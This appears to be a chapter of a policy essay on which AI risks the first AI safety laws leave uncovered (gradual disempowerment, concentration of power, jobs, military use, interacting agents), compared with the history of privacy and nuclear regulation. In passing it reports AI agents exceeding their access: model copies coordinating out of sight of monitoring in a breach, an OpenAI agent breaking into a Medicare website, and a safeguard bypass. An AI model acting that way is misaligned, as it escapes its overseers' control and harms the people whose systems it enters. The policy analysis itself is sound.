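*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, institutions need people less, and voting, striking or shopping elsewhere has less effect. Competition makes it hard for one firm or country to hold back, because a rival that hands more decisions to AI may be cheaper and faster. Losing influence in one part of society can also weaken people's influence in others, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers lobby a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes.

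A town might start by using AI to draft replies to planning applications, then two years later let it recommend decisions for an official to sign. When two of the four planners retire, the town saves money by not replacing them. In the sixth year the supplier updates the system, and approvals for flats near the river rise from 10 a year to 25. Nobody left in the office knows enough to tell whether the new advice is better than the old or a mistake that will put flats where they will flood.

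The town has broken no rule, and nothing has happened that anybody would report. It also hasn't lost control in the EU code's sense, because it could still cancel its contract tomorrow, even though it could no longer do the work itself. Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems cover parts of the problem, such as whether a person has a meaningful role in a particular decision, but not how much an organisation has handed over in total.

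A government could require public bodies to show every year that they can still do essential work without a particular AI system. If the town handled 50 of its 1,000 applications by hand, at eight hours each, the exercise would take 400 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's year. That modest amount of work would preserve some skill. The requirement would be harder to apply to private companies, because those that paid for the exercise would lose business to foreign competitors that did not.

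The evidence for the full scenario is thin. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from theory and historical comparison. People have handed work to experts, bureaucracies and autopilots before without losing political control, and voters keep the legal power to tax AI companies even if they no longer work. It is unclear whether voters can still use such powers once governments stop depending on voters. States funded by oil instead of taxes are often less democratic, but there are exceptions, such as Norway. The early stages are easier to document. For example, clerks at Polish job centres almost never changed the program's result.

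### Power in a few hands

People could also lose power to other people whose AI does exactly what they tell it to. A minister who wants to harass the opposition with tax audits needs inspectors to carry them out. Suppose 500 inspectors each audit one opposition donor, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 percent. If five technicians running AI agents could do the same work, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. Reliable and obedient AI makes this risk worse, so developers cannot solve it by making their models safer in the usual sense.

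Much already depends on a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. The president of the European Commission then said she would bring the leading companies together to discuss it. Their support may be welcome, but it left a question that concerns everybody largely to the people with the most at stake commercially. METR's assessment was also limited by its dependence on companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR acknowledged that criticising companies might affect its future access to them.

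The safety laws barely address this risk. The EU code mentions it in passing, and New York has a rule on disclosing owners. The American definitions of catastrophe would not cover an unlawful seizure of influence without violence, and they also exclude lawful federal activity. The EU's AI Act does not apply to national security.

Competition law can block mergers and punish abuse by dominant firms, but it cannot stop a government from misusing AI. It can even hinder an agreement among the leading companies to slow AI development, because regulators might treat the agreement as a cartel unless governments had authorised it.

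A rule aimed at this risk could make developers and ministries keep a record of who instructs their most capable systems and for what purpose, overseen by an inspector who answers to parliament. Hesse's commissioner had a similar position in 1970, but without power over the systems he watched. The record would be a valuable target for spies, and security services would resist it. Some people also argue that constitutions, courts and elections are better protection than a new AI agency, which an ambitious government could capture. This is a good argument against giving one agency wide powers, but it is less persuasive as a reason to do nothing, because courts can judge only the cases that someone brings to them.

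### Jobs

AI can remove jobs by doing tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them. In the past, lower costs usually created demand for other work, and people moved into it. Pessimists argue that AI might learn the new tasks as quickly as people do, which earlier machines could not do.

Nobody has settled whether this will happen. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Even if that is accurate, an employer could either dismiss most of its staff or attempt far more projects, and Anthropic has a strong reason to do the latter while it races its competitors. *The Triple Revolution* made a similar prediction in 1964, and American employment then grew for decades. That is a reason to be cautious about the current forecast, though it is weak evidence about machines that can do most intellectual work.

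The AI safety laws do not address job losses. The AI Act's delayed rules on hiring will protect an applicant from a badly designed system but will not help if the employer no longer needs to hire anyone. Older laws on layoff notices and works councils still cover part of the problem. Since 2025, New York has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether AI or other automation contributed to the layoff.

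One option for the rest is wage insurance. If a translator who earned 40,000 euros a year takes a job paying 28,000, the insurance could cover half the difference for two years, a total of 12,000 euros. Covering 100,000 such workers would cost 1.2 billion euros. This would help people who find worse jobs but not those who find none, and if there were millions of either, the government would need much more money. A tax on automation could raise it, but officials would have to define automation and decide whether it includes ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

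Measures to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, such as wage insurance, belong in labour, tax and welfare law. An office that tests whether AI models could help someone make nerve agents has no special knowledge of wage insurance. Leaving jobs out of AI safety law is therefore a problem only if governments assume that the new laws have dealt with AI as a whole.

### Military use

Armed forces use AI to sort sensor data, suggest targets and guide weapons. AI's speed makes it attractive for each task but leaves people less time to question the results. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If the crew needs 20 seconds to understand a warning and 20 more to respond, they have 10 seconds left to question it. A navy may reasonably let a machine fire at the missile. It is harder to decide whether to use the same machine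 against vehicles or people, where a mistake can kill civilians or start a war, as Wiener feared in 1960.

These systems are moving from trials into the regular structure of the military. The Pentagon aims to have a command that unites its drone efforts in operation by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

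The AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Data protection law made a comparable exception in 1995. The international law of war still applies to attacks that use AI, so commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But the treaties do not specify how much of that judgement commanders may leave to a machine.

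On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision covers weapons, so it would probably not reach software that only advises a commander, even though a commander with 50 seconds to decide may follow the advice every time.

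A useful treaty could require human approval for attacks on people, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. They can count missile silos from a satellite, but a drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its targets, and an army can change that with a software update. Governments that obey the rule also risk losing to those that do not. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine does not panic or seek revenge, and might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. That may be true in some settings, but armies have little reason to publish the evidence that would show it.

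### Many agents at once

A group of AI agents can cause harm that no agent would cause alone. Suppose a hospital chain's purchasing agent orders 10 percent more saline whenever the supplier's delivery times lengthen, and the supplier's agent quotes longer delivery times whenever orders rise. An order of 1,000 bags grows to about 2,600 after ten rounds. Other hospitals cannot get saline, although patients need no more of it than before. Both agents have followed their instructions, and testing either one separately would have revealed nothing wrong.

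The Hugging Face breach provides some real-world evidence. According to Küsters's summary of an account that two OpenAI employees gave in August 2026, many copies of the model had shared what they learned, so one copy's discovery helped the others. OpenAI stopped the sharing, but it resumed within two days. The company's monitoring missed the activity, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. In Anthropic's July incidents, by contrast, each copy of Claude acted alone.

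The laws can reach a group of agents from one developer, at least after release, because that developer must assess its model and report serious incidents. They work much less well when agents from several companies interact. Companies are expected to assess their own models under the EU code and to follow their own frameworks under California law. In the saline case, the hospital chain and the supplier may have bought their agents from different firms. Neither firm could see the whole loop, and each could honestly report that its product had worked as designed.

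Circuit breakers stop all trading on a stock exchange without anyone first having to find out whose program is to blame. Operators of other markets could likewise pause automated orders that grow unusually fast, and could require each agent to identify its owner. But a pause with too low a threshold would block a hospital's urgent order during an epidemic, and identifying owners would let operators build detailed records of what everyone buys.

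A sceptic could reply that people caused bank runs and shortages long before AI, and that financial and medical regulators already know how to handle them. This is a reasonable answer for markets with a strong regulator. There is also little evidence of serious harm from interactions between different companies' agents, so a general statute might fix the wrong problem. Requiring companies to keep records of their agents' dealings with outsiders would be a less burdensome first step, since investigators would need the records to work out how any harm occurred.

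## Will AI safety concerns be narrowed in the same way?

The first AI safety laws leave seven risks wholly or partly uncovered, and it is unclear whether legislators will return to them. Some observers expect AI law to stay as partial as data protection law and think this will do serious harm. Others expect much the same but are fairly content with it. Some think AI is already on a different path because governments treat it as a security matter, and others doubt that one episode from the 1970s can predict anything. Few of them use the word "narrowing", but their arguments bear on it directly.

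### Much will be lost

One reason for pessimism is that courts and regulators usually need somebody with a complaint, a recognisable loss and documents that prove it before they can act. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as part of the reason the United States never created a general right to data protection. Lawyers were unsure whether many ways of handling information did enough harm to justify a legal remedy.

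The article also reports an argument by the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz that a country without protective privacy laws becomes less likely to adopt them later. This is partly because the people who benefit from the lack of laws are organised, while those who lose from it are not. Suppose a company sells planning software to 300 town halls, and a proposed rule would make each town show every year that it can still work without the software. The company expects to lose 5 million euros a year. Two million residents would each gain something worth about 10 euros, or 20 million in all. The rule is worth having, but the company will hire a lobbyist to oppose it, and few residents will give up an evening to support it for a gain of 10 euros.

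Ignacio Cofone, who teaches AI law at Oxford, adds that harms from data are often relational rather than individual, so laws based on each person's consent address them poorly. In the University of Oxford podcast *Accelerating AI Ethics* (2026), he recommends regulating how organisations use data more than how they collect it. He does not think failure is inevitable. In an earlier University of Oxford (2025) interview, he said that people regulating AI could learn from "all the mistakes that we made in regulating data".

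Pessimists also have reason to worry that effective AI rules will come too late. France restricted decisions based on automated profiles in 1978, but it took another 45 years for the EU's top court to hold a credit agency accountable for its scores. A late correction was still possible because the harm was a refused loan, but it may be impossible if the harm is an AI system that people can no longer stop.

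### A narrow law is worth having

In *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI*, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, vice president for global policy at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank in Washington, writes that lawmakers created data protection law in the 1960s and 1970s in response to automation, computers and the idea of future "thinking machines". She therefore thinks it is no accident that the first serious legal challenges to large language models came under this law, though some people were surprised because it seemed old-fashioned. She argues that current AI law and principles are, to some extent, the next generation of data protection law, and that they risk "missing the mark" if they do not build on it.

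In *More Speed, Less Haste*, Simon McDougall (2023), a former deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection authority, argues on practical grounds for regulating automated decisions in general, through an authority that already exists. His example is the state of Idaho, which cut people's medical assistance and refused to explain why, claiming that its software contained trade secrets. After a lawsuit, the American Civil Liberties Union found that the software was a badly built Excel spreadsheet that relied on incomplete data. A law about AI might not have covered the spreadsheet, although the patients lost just as much as if a neural network had made the mistake.

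McDougall also worries about delay. Most European data protection authorities needed about 18 months to get up to speed after the GDPR began to apply, even though many had decades of experience. A new AI regulator would start with less experience. He also fears a law written in a panic, like Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which officials cite as a model of bad drafting. But he says existing law misses some harms, including those to society, the environment and groups.

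Others agree that data protection law should stay central. In *The Paramountcy of Data Protection Law in the Age of AI (Acts)*, Smuha (2024) argues that it underpins and complements the EU's AI Act and gives critics a standard for judging the Act. The Martens Centre's *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act* (2025) proposes a duty of loyalty, which would require anyone processing personal data to act in the best interests of the people affected. Under that duty, the bank that charged Lena Hoffmann more because she looked after her father at a second address would find it hard to defend the charge. The Martens Centre thinks such a duty would allow a much simpler AI Act.

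This position is persuasive about decisions that affect particular people. Italy's Garante restricted ChatGPT within ten days because it already had a law and a staff. But data protection law can also make discrimination by AI systems harder to find. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many methods for finding it require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, that the law discourages companies from holding.

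Zanfir-Fortuna is right about the origins of data protection law, and Hesse and the French commission of 1975 support her account. But legislators turned only part of that early response into lasting rules. The next generation could inherit the narrow statutes without the broad worry behind them, and the statutes do little about an AI agent that breaks into a website but takes no personal data.

### AI as a matter of national security

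In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. The company was warning about its own product, and departments concerned with defence, trade and finance responded. In 1970, no comparable computer maker had told Washington that its own machines were dangerous.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and invited developers to give the government access 30 days before a release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some people involved had wanted to make the tests compulsory.

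Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody, and Fable 5 did not return to the public until 30 June. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the trigger was apparently a way around the models' safeguards that Amazon's security researchers had found. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the letter went out after a 24-hour scramble. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

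OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. Official approval for a broad launch was reported 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's steps, though not licensing individually, together amounted to it because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre opposes the administration but concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. A forum post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, had already called the June order compulsory in practice.

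Secrecy is part of this pattern. The administration finished its testing framework in August, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Rasser reaches a similar diagnosis through a different argument and wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and protection against capture by industry.

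These events show that AI can provoke much harsher measures than those in early data protection law, but they don't yet show a settled system. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump promised in September to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A week later he said company leaders had signed an accord with internal and external reviews, which the headline of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) calls self-policing.

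The security response was also narrow. It focused on hacking and on who could use the models, and much less on what a model might do on its own. On 19 June, while Anthropic's models were offline, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare website. The order to Anthropic could not have prevented this, because it did not cover OpenAI's products.

A security approach could be broader. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set and publish hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

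### What nuclear power and gene splicing add

Critics of the comparison point out that data protection is a single case, and one that anybody looking for an example of narrowing would pick. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports the same difficulty, because history happened once, the surviving records may be biased, and nobody can rerun events with one thing changed.

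One case is only weak evidence that concerns about AI safety will narrow too, as a rough calculation shows. An old statistical rule estimates the chance of an event from past cases alone, by adding one to the number of times it happened and dividing by the number of cases plus two. With no cases, the estimate is one half. One case in which fears about a technology narrowed raises it to two thirds, and three out of three would raise it to four fifths. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, and people dispute whether AI is like earlier technologies.

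Nuclear power took a different course. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Congress gave a government commission a monopoly over the material for bombs and the plants that made it. An act of 1954 let private companies build reactors, but they needed a permit to start construction and then a licence to operate. Because the state had owned the technology first, nobody had to persuade an established industry to accept licensing. AI companies, by contrast, built their products privately before they faced the question of permission. Hatz lists this among the main differences between nuclear power and AI, along with the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima.

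Licensing did not cover every fear about reactors either. When New Hampshire objected that a planned plant would heat the Connecticut River, the commission replied that its job was limited to radiation, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1969. The commission had to consider such effects only after a new environmental law and a 1971 court ruling. It also both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

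Recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, is closer to AI in one respect, because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm. In 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that the scientists combined a voluntary moratorium with safety guidelines and a recommendation that the research continue. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, made safety guidelines a condition of its grants. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The feared microbes did not appear, and the institutes relaxed the rules within a few years.

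The grant conditions did not bind private companies without federal money, and the Asilomar organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Some AI developers might like a similar arrangement. But the biologists depended on a public funder that could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, and no agency has that power over a company that raises billions itself.

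| Technology | Who raised the alarm | First main controls | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Scientists, critics, the press | Duties for record-keepers | Jobs, expert power, runaway machines |
| Nuclear power | Scientists and governments | State monopoly, then licences | Heat from reactors, until 1971 |
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves | Conditions on public grants | Private firms, weapons, ethics |
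| Advanced AI | Developers and scientists | Duties to assess and report | Most internal use, concentration of power |

The sceptics are right that the computer case cannot show which form AI regulation will take, since the three older technologies ended up with three different forms. The law left out some concern each time, which slightly favours the pessimists, but this is weak evidence because every law leaves something out. The length of the gap is more useful to know, and it ranged from a couple of decades for the heated river to half a century so far for the power of officials with computers.

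Hatz's review also describes a short period after 1945 when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve an American lead. A vivid fear can make ambitious rules possible for a few years, and a government that waits may miss the chance.

### The six reasons, applied to AI

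Four of the six conditions that helped decide which fears about computers became rules affect AI safety concerns in the same way. The fifth, expert opinion, has reversed. The sixth, the need for a complainant, still matters little for passing a law.

Legislators did not wait for victims before regulating AI. The EU's code of practice covers loss of control, for example, though nobody has yet sued over it. Complainants matter more once a rule exists. The first lawsuit over the June order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, which argued that the government had exceeded its powers. Someone who loses a useful tool knows it right away and can put a price on the loss, whereas nobody can show a judge how much safer they were during those 18 days. Some plaintiffs do want tighter restrictions, such as the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but the people with the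 clearest losses will often want fewer.

Existing legal concepts are strongly shaping AI law. The Commerce Department used export law because it was available, although according to an analysis Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server. The EU borrowed from product safety law, and California measures harm in deaths and dollars. Weapons and cyberattacks fit these concepts easily because governments already treat them as crimes or security threats, but an AI system that escapes without hurting anyone doesn't fit any of them well.

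Officials also still need something they can check. They can check computing power and published frameworks, and test scores in part. There is no agreed measure of the pace of AI research or of how much a town hall has handed over to its software.

Nearly every AI statute lets organisations comply and carry on, the condition that best predicted which fears became law in the 1970s. California's off-switch requirement and New York's release ban were dropped, while the duties to document and report remained. The export order is an exception because it stopped a product, but it lasted 18 days for Fable 5, and the companies kept developing models throughout. No government has yet made a leading developer permanently give up a line of work.

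Events have mattered even more for AI than they did for computers. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) notes that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the AI Act, said in early 2023 that it would not cover generative AI in depth. By December, after a year of ChatGPT, negotiators had agreed on special duties for the largest models. Most of the events of 2026 were break-ins or demonstrations of hacking skill, so hacking gets the attention. If a planning office's staff slowly forget how to do their own work, probably no event will draw attention to it.

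Expert opinion is the biggest change since 1973. It largely explains why loss of control appears in any law, but it has not made the rules strict. Many of the experts who now voice this fear work for the companies that the rules govern. A company can sincerely fear its own product and still prefer rules that it helped to write and that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

### Two forecasts made from privacy law

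Wolff and colleagues compared the draft AI Act with the GDPR. They thought the draft's weakest point was that companies would largely define their own standards for reducing risk. To prove a GDPR violation, an authority need only show that a company used personal data without a legal basis. It is much less clear how an official would prove that a developer's risk reduction was inadequate. Wolff and colleagues also noted that many of the largest early GDPR fines were for data breaches that the previous law had already covered, and suspected that regulators prefer familiar rules. On that reasoning, regulators might pursue AI companies under the GDPR and leave the AI Act as "more of a symbolic piece of regulation".

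Part of this has proved correct. The Garante used the GDPR against OpenAI long before the AI Act could be enforced, and Meta received the largest GDPR fine so far for data transfers that broke a type of rule dating from 1995. Self-regulation also continues, since Halden sets its own limit for an unacceptable score.

They overestimated how easily the GDPR would work, though. They thought it practically impossible for a developer to rely on legitimate interests when training on web data, but the European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that a developer sometimes can. A Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine. The AI Act now has an office with real powers, and whether the Act is symbolic depends on what the Commission does about OpenAI and Anthropic. Foitzik, a company's data protection officer, reaches a milder version of the same conclusion in *What privacy frameworks can teach us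 for implementing AI*. He thinks self-assessment is fine for many uses but may not be enough for risky ones, such as health care, where he wants a formal process with public participation.

The other forecast was about speed. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) estimated that AI was moving from principles to regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. The EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995, 15 years after the OECD published its privacy guidelines, while the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the OECD published its AI principles. The estimate was rough and allowed for the OECD having been late on data protection and early on AI. For AI, it measured the time to a proposed law, not to one in force. Three of the four researchers also worked for a gambling software company, which had reasons to dislike hasty rules.

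The gap looks wider with the later dates. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, five years after the OECD's AI principles, while the data protection directive came 15 years after the OECD's privacy guidelines. That would make AI legislation about three times as fast. But the comparison depends on the starting date. Hesse passed its law in 1970 and Sweden in 1973, before the OECD had written anything on privacy. Hesse took five years from the American data centre proposal of 1965, while the EU took nine years from 2015, when an open letter from AI researchers called for work on safety.

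Percy and colleagues worried that fast legislation would be ineffective. The EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI partly supports this, since legislators moved quickly and the technical standards did not keep up. But slow legislation could also be ineffective. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, a parliament would have to work twice as fast as it did in the 1980s just to keep up with one company.

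### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about the safest place to start rather than the forecast. Zanfir-Fortuna and Cofone could agree on which risks the present laws miss and still differ on where to begin. If most harm from AI will come through decisions about people, then a tested law with experienced officials is the best tool available, and its gaps can wait. But if the worst harm would be sudden or irreversible, those gaps can't wait, even if the law has worked well for credit scoring.

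People also disagree about whether a first narrow law makes a second one more or less likely. Strahilevitz's pessimistic-sounding argument concerns countries that passed no protective law at all. Europe started with narrow statutes and later added rights over automated decisions, larger fines and court rulings against mass data storage. The United States never extended its Privacy Act to companies. That contrast suggests that a narrow AI law is a better start than none. It doesn't prove that later laws will address the remaining fears, because nearly all of Europe's additions concerned personal data.

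People who see AI as a security matter disagree with the others mainly about who will decide. They expect ministers and security agencies to act quickly and in private, using whatever powers they have. This can stop a dangerous model within a day, as the June order showed, but citizens cannot check whether the government acted because of a real danger, a rival's complaint or a grudge. Security was the reason secret files were left out of data protection law in the 1970s, and it is now the reason for the strongest controls on AI. In both cases the public has had to trust the government's account of what it was doing.

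Sceptics would want to see the pessimists' predictions tested before believing them, and Australia will soon provide a test. Its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, prompted by a break-in that apparently exposed nobody's personal data. If the law requires developers to keep control of their internal agents, the pessimists have overestimated how much lawmakers need a victim whose personal data was exposed. If it mainly sets a deadline for reporting incidents to the right contact, the pessimists will have a second case of concerns being narrowed, after data protection.
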